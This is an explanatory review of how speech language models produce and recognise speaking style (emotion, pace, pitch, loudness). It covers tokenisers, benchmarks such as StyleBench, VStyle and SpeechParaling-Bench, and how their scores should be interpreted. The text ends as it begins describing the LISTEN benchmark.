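# Style control and style understanding in speech language models

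## Speech language models and the two capabilities

A speech language model is a language model that takes speech as input and, in most of the systems discussed here, also answers in speech. The style of speech is the emotion, volume, pace, pitch and accent with which someone says the words. Much of this style lies in prosody, which *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025) defines as pitch, tempo, loudness and some subtler qualities of the voice. Written text lacks much of what prosody conveys. Research on human voices has long studied both how speakers express an emotion acoustically and how listeners recognise it, which the review *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* calls encoding and decoding. Speech language models need both abilities, and a model that is good at one may be bad at the other.

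When someone says "I got the job" in a sad voice, the words are good news but the voice suggests that something is wrong. The recording would probably be slow, low-pitched and quiet. In *AlbEmo*, a dataset of Albanian sentences read in seven emotional styles, sad clips were the longest (3.7 seconds on average, against 2.8 for fearful ones), the lowest in pitch and the softest. These are tendencies, and listeners name the emotion in a voice sample correctly only about 60% of the time, according to *Analysis of emotional prosody as a tool for differential diagnosis*, a pilot study of people with cognitive impairments.

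To test style understanding, a tester could play a recording of this sentence and ask which emotion the speaker expresses. The correct answer is a word, "sadness". She could also ask for an open-ended description of the voice, a task researchers call speaking-style captioning. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes generating speech from instructions as the same task in reverse.

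She could instead ask the model to say "I got the job" sadly. This requires style control, the ability to produce speech in a style that the user or developer has asked for. In the control task of *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), a Chinese-English test set of 1,001 samples, for example, the model must repeat a sentence with specified vocal features.

Or she could say "I got the job" sadly and ask for nothing. A cheerful "Congratulations!" would fit her words but not her tone. A better reply would be gentle and might ask what is wrong. Choosing a fitting reply and tone based on the speaker's voice, when nobody has requested a style, is called style adaptation. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes control from adaptation by whether there is an explicit command, and notes that obeying a command is little evidence that a model can choose a style by itself. Adaptation draws on both style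 understanding and style control. The model has to recognize the sadness, choose a response and then speak it in the right tone, so a poor reply does not reveal which step failed.

Finally, she could tell the model to speak sadly for the whole conversation and keep talking to it. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tests this in dialogues where the model replies four times. This is still a test of control, but the model must also keep following the instruction from the first turn through its fourth reply.

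### From waveform to reply

Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give a general scheme that covers most of these systems. A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers that trace the air pressure at a microphone. An audio encoder converts the waveform into a much shorter sequence of representations. An adapter reshapes that sequence to suit a language model, which usually began as a text model. The language model generates an output one step at a time, and a speech decoder turns the output back into a waveform:

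$$H = \mathrm{Enc}(X), \qquad A = \mathrm{Seq}(\mathrm{Adp}(H)), \qquad Y = \mathrm{Dec}(A)$$

Here $X$ is the incoming waveform, $H$ its encoded form, $A$ the sequence the language model generates, and $Y$ the speech the user hears.

The encoded form $H$ can be a series of continuous vectors (lists of real numbers, also called embeddings) or a series of speech tokens, which are discrete units from a fixed inventory, like the word pieces in a text model. The two main kinds of speech tokens are phonetic tokens and audio codec tokens. To make phonetic tokens, developers usually cluster the vectors from a speech encoder and give each stretch of audio the number of its nearest cluster. These tokens track speech sounds closely but drop much of what is particular to the speaker. Audio codec tokens come from compression software designed to rebuild the original recording, so they keep more acoustic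 detail, but each moment of sound often takes several of them.

Many models generate text before or alongside speech tokens and use it to guide the speech. This lets the system use what its language model learned from written text, which is far more plentiful than recorded speech.

Some systems have no speech output. Arora and colleagues call them speech-aware text models and give SALMONN and Qwen-Audio-Chat as examples. Such a model might label a sad recording correctly but cannot say anything in a sad voice, so the gap between its understanding and control of style comes from its architecture.

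A cascade, which joins a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser in series, has the opposite gap. It can speak in a requested style, but if only text passes between its parts, it has no access to the style of the user's voice. "I got the job" reaches the text model as the same four words whether or not the speaker sounds delighted, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a text-only link discards prosody before it can affect the reply. The developer can still control the style of the reply by sending the style instruction straight to the synthesiser. Lin and colleagues did this with a cascade of GPT-5 mini and Gemini-TTS, repeating the instruction at every turn, and its success rate on emotions fell by no more than three percentage points after the first turn.

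### Where style can be lost

An end-to-end model carries sound, or a representation of it, from input to output. This avoids the text-only link, but the model can still lose style at several points.

The encoder is the earliest of them. Token sequences are long, and researchers often shorten them by merging identical neighbours, so a drawn-out vowel and a clipped one can become the same token. Arora and colleagues note that this discards duration, which is part of what makes sad speech sound slow. Researchers disagree about whether phonetic tokens keep the rest of prosody. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) attributes the disagreement to earlier studies judging tokens by performance on some later task, which also depends on the training data and the decoder. A more direct check is to train a small network to recover the pitch curve from the tokens alone. *Kanade*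 (2026) reports that tokenisers differ in how much of the curve such a network can recover.

Style can also survive the encoder and go unused inside the language model. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), which represents speech through tokens selected from a text vocabulary, trained a simple classifier to predict a recording's emotion from those tokens. The classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 23.7% for always guessing the most common emotion. The tokens almost never included words naming an emotion, so the classifier was not just relying on explicit labels. But a separately trained classifier like this (a "probe") shows only that the information is available in the tokens, not that the language model uses it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with cascades built on the same text models. It concluded that the speech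 models behave much like hidden cascades because they retain paralinguistic features (information carried by the voice and not by the words) but fail to use them. The paper attributes this failure to the training objectives, not the architecture.

The last place style can be lost is the output. A decoder can only render what the language model passes to it. If the output tokens specify the speech sounds but not the pitch, the decoder has to supply the pitch itself, and the language model's correct choice of a sad tone will not reach the audio.

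### Spirit LM and tokens for pitch and style

*SPIRIT LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to repair the token stage, shows how much depends on that stage. The model is Llama 2, a text model with seven billion parameters, trained further on a mixture of text, speech, and sequences that switch between the two at word boundaries. It has two versions, Base and Expressive. Base represents speech only by phonetic tokens, 25 a second before merging, from an inventory of 501. Expressive adds 12.5 pitch tokens a second, each one of 64 codes that summarise the pitch curve, and one style token a second, which assigns that second of audio to one of 100 clusters of expressive style. The three kinds of token are arranged in a single sequence by time, so the model learns to predict pitch and style in the same way as speech sounds.

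The researchers first tested the tokens without the language model by encoding recordings and decoding them straight back into sound. They then measured the decoded audio's word error rate (the number of recognition errors divided by the number of words in the reference text), style accuracy (how often a classifier still identified the original expressive style) and pitch error (the share of short audio frames with the wrong pitch).

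| Version of the recording | Word error rate (%) | Style accuracy (%) | Pitch error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original audio | 16.2 | 65.2 | – |
| Rebuilt from Base tokens | 23.4 | 20.4 | 0.40 |
| Rebuilt from Expressive tokens | 23.2 | 41.4 | 0.16 |

The two token sets preserve the words about equally well. The Expressive tokens score twice as high on style, but still far below the original audio. Measuring only word errors would miss the difference in style between the two sets.

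Nguyen and colleagues gave the language model spoken prompts, with the same sentences read in positive, negative and neutral voices, and let it continue them. A classifier then judged whether each continuation kept the sentiment. When the continuation was speech, the Base version and a cascade both scored 0.33, which is chance, and the Expressive version scored 0.54. When the continuation was text, the Expressive version scored 0.36 and Base scored 0.34. So the Expressive version could carry a tone of voice forward in speech, but when it wrote text, its words matched the tone barely more often than chance. The text condition doesn't quite test understanding, because the model wasn't asked to name the tone, but it is an early sign that a model can use style when it speaks and still make almost no use of it when it writes.

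The extra tokens reduced accuracy from 61.0% to 56.9% on a spoken test in which the model picks the more sensible of two endings to a short story (chance is 50%). Nguyen and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to the longer sequences the model must handle.

### Why hearing a style and producing it can separate

A speech language model uses style understanding to label or describe the style of a recording, and style control to turn text and an instruction into speech. It learns understanding from recordings paired with the names of emotions, and control from instructions paired with expressive recordings. Training on one task does not directly correct the model's errors on the other.

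The instruction "speak sadly" is also language, so it means the same whether the user types it or says it in a flat voice. A model can follow it by linking the word "sadly" to slow, low, quiet output, without having connected a sad voice in its input with the word "sad". *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a clear example. Its developers added ten written symbols to the model's vocabulary for vocal events such as laughter, a sigh or a cough, and the model learned to produce each sound wherever its symbol appears in the text. Producing a sigh by reading a symbol doesn't show whether the model would notice a user's sigh.

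A model with access to the audio can still give a fluent but wrong account of the voice. In an example from Dutta (2026), *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, all six human annotators heard fear in a clip, but Gemini 3 answered happiness and explained that the voice had a bright, smiling quality. This single example does not show how often such errors occur. Dutta treats expressive generation as a requirement beyond understanding, one that needs its own control over how the acoustics and the words combine.

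Continuing a style also differs from producing it on command. Chen and colleagues gave their model the openings of sentences in various styles and had three people rate the continuations from 1 to 5. Continuations of whispered openings scored 3.27. After dialogue training, the researchers asked two versions of the model to whisper, and both scored 1.00. Anger showed the reverse pattern in one version, with 2.00 for continuation and 3.33 on request. This evidence is limited, because the whisper request was a single test item, only two of the five angry openings gave usable audio, and the dialogue training may itself have damaged the model's ability to whisper. Still, a model that can continue whispering evidently has some representation of a whisper, which need not be connected to the word "whisper".

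Even so, the two abilities need not separate. Spirit LM uses the same tokens for a sad voice in its input and output, so it could learn one representation for both. Many other models take in continuous vectors through one component and produce speech through another. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) describes a design of encoder, adaptor, language model and decoder as the most common. In that design, anything that hearing and speaking share must be in the language model between them.

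### Measuring pitch, loudness and pace

For three aspects of style a computer can measure the output directly, with no judgement about what it expresses.

Pitch is how people perceive fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, measured in cycles per second, or hertz. Only voiced sounds, such as vowels, have an F0, so pitch is usually summarized as the mean F0 over the voiced frames of a recording. *StyleBench* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of style control in conversation, measures pitch this way. Natural pitch varies so much between voices that the useful comparison is between two utterances in the same voice.

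The simplest measure of loudness is root mean square (RMS) energy. For a waveform with samples $s_1, \dots, s_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^2}$$

RMS treats all frequencies alike, but the human ear does not. Loudness units relative to full scale (LUFS) correct for this by weighting the frequencies before the calculation. The weighting follows *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), a broadcasting standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Levels are measured relative to the loudest level that a digital system can store, so ordinary speech has a negative value and −20 is louder than −30. An increase of one unit equals an increase of one decibel (ITU, 2014, which uses the equivalent name LKFS), so doubling the amplitude of a recording adds about six units.

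Pace is the number of words or syllables spoken per unit of time. "I got the job" has four words, so its pace is 240 words per minute when spoken in one second and 150 when spoken in 1.6 seconds. Lin and colleagues measure pace in words per minute, and Zhao and colleagues in syllables per minute. Both groups count from an automatic transcript, so if the speech recogniser drops words from fast speech, the measured pace will be too low.

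Turning a measurement into a score requires a rule for success, and that rule determines how to interpret the score. Lin and colleagues count an utterance as loud if its LUFS value exceeds, by any amount, that of the same model reading the same text at normal volume. A model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time, so a score of 50% on such a test indicates no control.

Emotion has no such measure, so researchers use human raters or an automatic emotion recogniser. The recognisers are themselves a weak point. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* that current ones do not generalise to synthetic voices.

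### Three senses of "distinct"

The claim that style control and style understanding are distinct can mean three things.

Calling style control and style understanding separate capabilities can mean that a model ranks high on control and low on understanding, or the reverse. This is the easiest claim to check and the easiest to get wrong, because the two tests use different scales and may differ in difficulty. If a model scores 80% on one test and 50% on the other, the gap may only reflect that the second test was harder. Comparing the ranks of several models on both tests is safer than comparing one model's two percentages.

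Independence between style control and style understanding can mean that training one leaves the other unchanged. To test this, researchers might teach a model to speak expressively and measure its emotion recognition before and after. An unchanged recognition score suggests independence, provided that the training worked and the score had room to change. It also matters which parts of the model the training could alter. If the developers adjusted only the speech decoder, recognition could not have changed, so the result provides little evidence about the language model.

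Or it can mean that the two capabilities use different internal components. To test this, researchers can find the parts of the network that are active when the model recognises sadness, switch them off, and see whether the model can still speak sadly.

In the instructed cascade, the two capabilities are distinct in all three senses, since the recogniser and synthesiser are separate programs. In an end-to-end model, they can be distinct in one sense but not another. Hearing and speaking might rely on one shared representation of sadness, but their scores could still diverge if a poor decoder ruins the speech. Or they might rely on separate components, but their scores could rise together because the same developers improved both.

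A correlation between the two scores does not establish a shared mechanism, because a common cause could raise both. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gaps between models in style control to training data and speech tokenisers, and either could plausibly improve understanding too. Tokens that keep pitch, as Spirit LM's do, make it available for both understanding and producing speech. The size and general quality of the language model may have a similar effect. The tests can also introduce a common cause. Ge and colleagues found that speech language models tend to infer emotion from the meaning of the words and ignore the voice, so a strong text model can score well on "understanding" with little help from the sound.

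A correlation between control and understanding scores cannot alone show whether the two are the same ability. If general model quality accounts for half of the variation in each score and unrelated skills account for the rest, the scores will correlate at 0.5. They will also correlate at 0.5 if control and understanding are the same ability but half of the variation in each score is measurement noise. Distinguishing these cases requires intervening on one capability, such as by training it or disabling the components behind it, and then measuring the other.

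## Asking a model to change how it speaks

When a voice assistant talks too fast, the user can say "slow down" and, if that isn't enough, "slower still". Zhao and colleagues built StyleBench (March 2026) around such requests. It contains 14,400 spoken dialogues in English and Chinese, each three turns long. In the first turn, the model answers a question in its normal voice. In the second, the user asks for an increase or decrease in emotion, speed, volume or pitch, and in the third for a further change in the same direction.

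A speech synthesiser reads the user's lines in a neutral tone, so the model needs only the words of each request. StyleBench therefore tests almost nothing but style control. The user asks again in the third turn, so the benchmark also largely avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues study, in which a model gradually drops a style that the user told it to keep.

The dataset's reference answers for the three turns use identical words, so only the delivery differs. But the models under test compose their own replies. If a model changes its wording as well as its voice, its pace and pitch may shift for reasons unrelated to the request.

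### Five models out of ten

Zhao and colleagues started with ten open models but tested style control in only five. They first had a text model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, rate how relevant each model's answers were, both for isolated questions and across whole dialogues. They kept only models that scored above 40% in dialogues, since a model has to follow the conversation to act on a request like "a bit more". MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 95% on isolated questions but 26% in dialogues. Freeze-Omni and SLAM-Omni also scored below 30% in dialogues, and two Mini-Omni models have no dialogue score.

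The filter is sensible, but it narrows the conclusions. MiniCPM-o might obey a single request to speak loudly, and these results would not show it.

### Two measures of control

The main score is the Valid Sample Percentage (VSP), the share of dialogues in which the model's voice changes in a way that is both "distinct" and "intended". Zhao and colleagues report it separately for the first and second change. They used a tenth of the dialogues for testing, with 160 for each of six emotions and 160 each for speed, volume and pitch. A model that speeds up as requested in 131 of 160 dialogues has a VSP of 81.88%.

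Style Variation Degree (SVD) measures the size of the change. With $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ as the measured speed, volume or pitch in the three turns, it is

$$\Delta_1 = \left|\frac{S_2 - S_1}{S_1}\right| \times 100\%, \qquad \Delta_2 = \left|\frac{S_3 - S_2}{S_2}\right| \times 100\%$$

Suppose a model speaks at 200 syllables per minute, then at 240 when the user asks it to speak faster, then at 252 when the user asks again. The first change is 40/200, or 20%, and the second is 12/240, or 5%. The formula ignores direction, but the researchers apply it only to valid responses, which have changed in the requested direction.

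Zhao and colleagues had people judge the emotional replies instead of using SVD, because they found that emotion2vec, a widely used emotion recogniser, was unreliable on the intensity of synthetic emotion. Its confidence often passed 0.95 straight away, which left no room to register a stronger emotion in the next turn.

The table gives VSP for the first and second change. The emotion column is the mean over anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, with a complete lack of response counted as zero.

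| Model | Emotion (%) | Speed (%) | Volume (%) | Pitch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 62.40 / 24.27 | 81.88 / 78.75 | 53.12 / 50.00 | 61.88 / 44.38 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 44.90 / 39.38 | 77.50 / 71.88 | 61.25 / 49.38 | 68.12 / 50.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.50 / 18.65 | 52.50 / 50.62 | 46.25 / 50.62 | 52.50 / 50.62 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.48 / 7.40 | 48.75 / 46.25 | 48.75 / 58.13 | 46.25 / 45.00 |
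| LLaMA-Omni2 | 0 / 0 | 50.00 / 49.38 | 50.00 / 41.25 | 55.00 / 46.88 |

The models differ greatly on emotion. Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads on every emotion at the first change, while LLaMA-Omni2 does not respond to any. Kimi-Audio loses its lead at the second change. Its score for anger falls from 68.75% to 15.63%, while that of Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Voice falls only from 50.63% to 36.88%. Zhao and colleagues explain that Kimi-Audio already sounds strongly emotional after the first request, which weakens the effect of the second. GLM-4-Voice is therefore better at making an emotion gradually stronger or weaker.

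### Scores near 50%

LLaMA-Omni2 scores 0% on emotion and 50% on speed, probably because it ignores both kinds of request. A model that ignores a request to speak faster will still pass about half the time by chance, as in the loudness test by Lin and colleagues. For emotion, human judges can decide that nothing has changed, so a model that ignores the request scores 0%.

With 160 dialogues, a model that changed its speech in a random direction would score between about 42% and 58% 95% of the time. The three weakest models together have 18 scores for speed, volume and pitch. Sixteen fall in this range and the other two, 41.25% and 58.13%, are just outside it, which is about what chance would produce. Qwen2.5-Omni's 52.50% on speed is therefore no evidence that it can speak faster or slower on request.

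This reasoning assumes that any change in the right direction counts as valid. Zhao and colleagues do not say how large a change must be to count as "distinct". If they required a minimum change, an unresponsive model would score below 50%, and a score of 50% would be evidence of some control. A minimum seems unlikely, because pace, loudness and pitch fluctuate by different amounts, and three models would probably not all score close to 50% on all of them if there were one.

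By the same standard, speed is the only feature that both leading models, Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice, clearly control at both steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that both have stronger control of speed, volume and pitch, but Kimi-Audio's volume scores, 53.12% and 50.00%, are as close to chance as Qwen2.5-Omni's. GLM-4-Voice can adjust its volume and pitch once, but its scores for the second adjustment are 49.38% and 50.00%.

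SVD also needs care, because it counts only changes in the requested direction and can therefore make ordinary fluctuation look like a response. LLaMA-Omni2's valid volume changes average 17.56% at the first step, nearly the same as Kimi-Audio's 17.94%, even though LLaMA-Omni2 seems not to respond to volume requests. A better baseline would be how much each model's voice varies when the user hasn't asked for a change. Kimi-Audio's average speed change of 29.94% is more convincing, since the three weakest models' changes are between 8% and 14%.

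### Training data

The five models have between seven and nine billion parameters, so size does not explain the gaps. Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations, training data and speech tokens. They observe that the weaker models trained mainly for conventional tasks such as speech recognition and spoken question answering. GLM-4-Voice learned from natural speech without transcripts, and Kimi-Audio from a dataset designed to improve style control.

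The developers' reports support the broad claim but make the contrast between the two leaders less clear. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the 700,000 hours of untranscribed speech that Zhao and colleagues mention. This speech supplied about 31 billion of the roughly 497 billion speech tokens in the training corpora. Most of the rest were synthetic tokens that the developers made from parts of ordinary text. The developers then fine-tuned the model on multi-turn dialogues that met specific requirements for speed, emotion or dialect. *StyleBench* does not mention this fine-tuning, although the dialogues resemble its test far more closely than untranscribed speech does.

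Zeng and colleagues also noticed that their model learned what to answer faster than it learned how to speak the answer. They split each training example into one part that taught the model to write a text reply to the user's speech and another that taught it to speak that reply. The same network went through the text part four times and the speech part 20 times.

The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers taught the model to speak in many styles with one voice. They hired a voice actor, who worked with a recording director to record more than 20 styles and emotions, with five levels of intensity for each emotion. The actor could not record every possible reply, so the developers used the recordings as prompts for Kimi-TTS, a speech synthesiser that can copy the voice, emotion and style of a three-second clip. For styles and accents outside the actor's range, they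 converted other people's speech into the actor's voice. They then trained Kimi-Audio on conversations in which the assistant's replies were produced in these ways.

Kimi-Audio also trained on unlabelled audio, about 13 million hours in all, many times more than GLM-4-Voice. Both leading models therefore trained on a lot of general speech as well as specially made style data, so their success doesn't show which kind of data mattered more. Training on five levels of emotional intensity looks like the right preparation for StyleBench, but Kimi-Audio still didn't produce a reliable second step there.

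Kimi-Audio learned to recognize emotion from different data, and its report lists five emotion recognition datasets totalling about 51 hours. In the style conversations, Kimi-TTS generated the users' lines in voices picked at random from more than 125,000. The developers could teach the assistant expressive speech without matching its tone to an emotion in the user's voice.

### Speech tokens

Zhao and colleagues' second explanation is that better speech tokens preserve more style. When they tokenized the same text spoken in different styles, the tokens differed. This is limited evidence, because two neutral readings of a sentence would probably also produce somewhat different tokens. A useful test would measure whether changing the style alters the tokens more than repeating the sentence in the same style does.

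They also credit GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser with "superior retention" of both meaning and sound compared with earlier designs. Zeng and colleagues built it from Whisper, a speech recogniser, by adding a layer that produces discrete tokens. They then trained it to keep recognising words. When they turned the tokens back into audio, the results were mixed:

| Tokeniser | Bits per second | Word error rate (%) | Similarity to original (VisQOL) | Predicted listener rating (MOSNet) |
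|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 175 | 8.43 | 2.52 | 3.39 |
| Mimi (used in Moshi) | 1,100 | 8.36 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| SpeechTokenizer, larger setting | 4,000 | 6.32 | 3.07 | 3.10 |

Higher is better in the last two columns. GLM-4-Voice's tokens produce pleasant speech from very little data, but the speech is less faithful to the original recording than either rival's. Speech can sound pleasant without keeping the speaker's tone, and none of these measures tests emotion or pitch, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that the tokens are unusually good at carrying style.

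Kimi-Audio uses the same tokens. This fits the explanation, since the two best models share a tokeniser, but it also means that the tokeniser cannot account for the differences between them. Kimi-Audio's developers say that tokens of this type focus on transcription and miss rich acoustic detail, so they add continuous vectors from Whisper to the model's input. The spoken output still passes through the tokens alone, so Kimi-Audio receives more acoustic detail than it can pass to its decoder.

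The tokens may help to explain why both models control speed best, pitch less well and volume worst at the first change. The tokeniser produces 12.5 tokens per second of audio, so a slower sentence takes more tokens, and the language model can control speed through the number it generates. Tokens designed for recognising words give it no such direct way to control volume. Researchers could test this conjecture by trying to recover speed, pitch and volume from the tokens.

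Another explanation is architectural. Zeng and colleagues point out that LLaMA-Omni, the predecessor of LLaMA-Omni2, attaches a speech synthesiser to a language model, so the language model controls the content but not the style. If LLaMA-Omni2 inherited this limitation, training only the language model on more style data would not fix it.

These five models differ in their training data, tokens, decoders and underlying text models, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without style data to isolate that data's effect. Isolating the effect of the tokens would require changing only the tokeniser, as Nguyen and colleagues roughly did with the two versions of Spirit LM.

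### VStyle and spoken instructions

StyleBench covers only open models and four simple aspects of style. *VStyle* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2025) also tested commercial models, using 1,523 spoken instructions in English and Chinese. Its results, reported in September 2025, cover four kinds of request. One kind names acoustic attributes such as age, speed or pitch, alone or in combination. Another describes a style in free language, and a third asks the model to play a character or a scene. In the last, called implicit empathy, an emotional user asks the model to talk like a friend and leaves the tone to the model. Chen and colleagues note that this last kind already involves inferring what the user has not stated.

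A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each reply in stages from 1 to 5. A reply with the wrong content gets 1, regardless of how it sounds. If the content is right, the reply gets 2 for the wrong style and 3 for a partly correct one. A reply that fully matches the requested style gets 4, or 5 if it also sounds natural.

The June 2025 version of GPT-4o Audio had the best English score, 4.05, and Doubao, a voice model from ByteDance, had the best Chinese score, 4.10. Both scored lower in the other language, with GPT-4o at 3.84 in Chinese and Doubao at 3.63 in English. Most open models scored between 2 and 3.

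The overall scores weight the four categories equally. *Interactive TTS* (2026) explains that requests combining several attributes count for half of the acoustic category's score. Applying these weights to the published scores gives the following category averages.

| Model and language | Acoustic attributes | Free instructions | Role-play | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 3.44 | 4.08 | 3.86 | 4.85 |
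| Doubao, Chinese | 3.98 | 3.58 | 4.12 | 4.74 |
| Kimi-Audio, Chinese | 3.17 | 2.61 | 2.62 | 4.02 |
| Step-Audio, English | 2.42 | 2.68 | 1.88 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Chinese | 2.51 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 4.65 |

Oddly, Qwen2.5-Omni is poor at producing a style that the user describes, but does almost as well as Doubao when the user describes none. Probably the users' words often reveal their emotion, and a kind reply in the model's usual friendly voice is good enough. A model that could choose and produce a fitting tone by itself could presumably also produce one on request. If so, a model can get a high empathy score with little control over its style, and perhaps little attention to the user's voice.

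The staged scoring also mixes failures of style control with other failures. Kimi-Audio averaged 1.55 on English pitch requests. Since every reply with the right content scores at least 2, at least 45% of its replies must have had the wrong content. Its pitch control may also be bad, but the average does not show how bad.

This helps explain a conflict with the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*. In an April 2025 test by Kimi-Audio's developers, people rated the models from 1 to 5, and Kimi-Audio beat GPT-4o on speed control (4.30 to 4.21) and emotion control (4.27 to 4.05). In VStyle's English test, GPT-4o is far ahead on both. In the Chinese test, Kimi-Audio leads on speed, 3.45 to 3.10, and nearly ties on emotion. Which model scores better on style control can therefore depend on the language and on how the test treats mistakes in the words.

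To check the judge model, Zhan and colleagues had five trained annotators rate about half of the instructions. In English, the judge agreed with single annotators fairly well, though a little less than they agreed with each other. The rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.79. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.77, but this is not quite comparable with the 0.79 because averaging five people's ratings removes much of their individual noise.

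### Changing style within a sentence

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (April 2026) widens the range of styles to more than 100 features, including sarcasm, yawning and a hesitant tone. It has three tasks. In the control task, the model repeats a sentence in a given style. In the variation task, it must change style partway through a sentence, for instance from happy to sad or from a whisper to a normal volume. In the adaptation task, the model hears a remark whose meaning depends partly on the speaker's voice and must respond appropriately.

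A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model, which is Doubao in Chinese and Gemini Audio (Gemini 2.5 Flash) in English. A win earns one point and a tie half a point. The scores below are percentages of points won against the baseline, so they don't directly measure how many requests a model fulfilled.

| Model | Overall | Control | Variation | Adaptation |
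|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| Doubao (baseline) | 70.84 | 71.86 | 54.09 | 58.21 |
| GPT Audio | 39.09 | 35.57 | 63.33 | 40.18 |
| Gemini Audio | 28.18 | 29.64 | 29.17 | 23.04 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 14.34 | 4.72 | 5.83 | 49.29 |
| **English** | | | | |
| Gemini Audio (baseline) | 64.97 | 66.49 | 61.08 | 52.37 |
| GPT Audio | 49.39 | 46.38 | 52.92 | 57.68 |
| Doubao | 31.39 | 28.05 | 22.50 | 46.07 |
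| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 15.52 | 6.75 | 5.00 | 48.57 |

In English, Gemini Audio and the August 2025 version of GPT Audio almost tied. Gemini Audio won 50.61% of the points in their direct comparison and GPT Audio won 49.39%. Their scores differ by more than 15 points because Gemini Audio is the baseline, and its 64.97 is an average over all its opponents, including the much weaker Qwen models, with more weight on the stronger ones. In Chinese, Doubao does lead GPT Audio, by about 61 to 39, but the scores make the lead look larger.

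For a developer who wants one steady style in Chinese, Doubao is a better choice than GPT Audio, but GPT Audio is better for changes of style within a sentence. Such changes seem to be the hardest task for the models as a group, since the judge's marks before any comparison average 56.5 out of 100 for variation, 66.0 for control and 68.6 for adaptation.

Qwen3-Omni-Realtime shows the same pattern as its predecessor in VStyle. It gets about 5% of the points when it has to produce a specified style in Chinese, and about 49% when it has to adapt to the user. The adaptation task also rewards relevant content and fluent speech, so a model with little control of its voice can compete through its choice of words.

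The researchers compared the judge's ranking of the models with a human ranking based on 416 pairs of replies. The rank correlation was 1.00 in English and 0.90 in Chinese. With five models, 0.90 means that two adjacent models swapped places. These results support the judge's ranking of the models, but they are little evidence that the judge is right about any particular reply.

Finally, they examined Gemini Audio's 67 failures on the 190 Chinese adaptation samples and attributed 29 of them (43.3%) to neglect of the user's tone. In one case, a user said sarcastically that something was "perfect", and the model replied that it was glad to hear it. Sixty-seven failures by one model in its weaker language are too narrow a basis for a general rate, but they do show that some poor replies begin with a failure to recognize the user's style, not a failure to produce one.

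### Newer models and commercial controls

All these scores describe models from 2025 or earlier, so some of the weaknesses above may no longer exist, particularly in commercial systems. The scores do not cover Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) or GPT-Realtime 2 (May 2026), which *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) evaluates, or GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026. Some recent evaluations of voice models, such as *SPEARBench* (2026) and *People Making Conversation* (2026), focus on how natural a conversation is rather than whether the model speaks more slowly when told to.

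Another approach is to use separate components for understanding and control. The system in *Interactive TTS* (September 2026) first infers a style from the context and writes it as an instruction, which a speech generator then follows. Developers can test each step separately, so when the tone is wrong, they can tell which step failed.

Commercial speech synthesisers already offer fine control of the second step. In September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a cheaper Flash-Lite version. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that developers can describe a voice's timbre, accent and pacing in ordinary language, or copy a consenting speaker's voice from a 30-second sample. They can also add cues to each line of a script for changes of pace and wordless sounds. An earlier model from April, described in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash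 TTS*, has settings for pace, tone and accent, and tags that change the expression in mid-sentence. It accepts only text, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview*, so a developer can make it turn from cheerful to sad halfway through "I got the job" but cannot give it a recording of that change to imitate.

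## Recognising emotion when words and voice disagree

When Gemini Audio answered a sarcastic "perfect" as if the user were pleased, it may have missed the tone, or detected it and replied to the words anyway. Asking a model to name the speaker's emotion may not show which, because people's tone usually matches their words, so a model can often name the right emotion from the words alone.

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) includes the test sentence "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" If the speaker sounds happy, a system that uses only the transcript and one that uses only the sound will both answer "happy", so the test can't distinguish them. If she sounds angry, the first will still answer "happy", while the second will answer "angry".

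Now suppose she says it four times, once each in an angry, happy, neutral and sad voice, and the question is always about her voice. The system that reads the transcript answers "happy" every time and is right once. By consistently following the words, it scores 25%, the same as random guessing among four options.

### LISTEN

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates words from voice with a benchmark called LISTEN. It has four conditions and 7,939 multiple-choice questions about short clips from existing collections of human speech.

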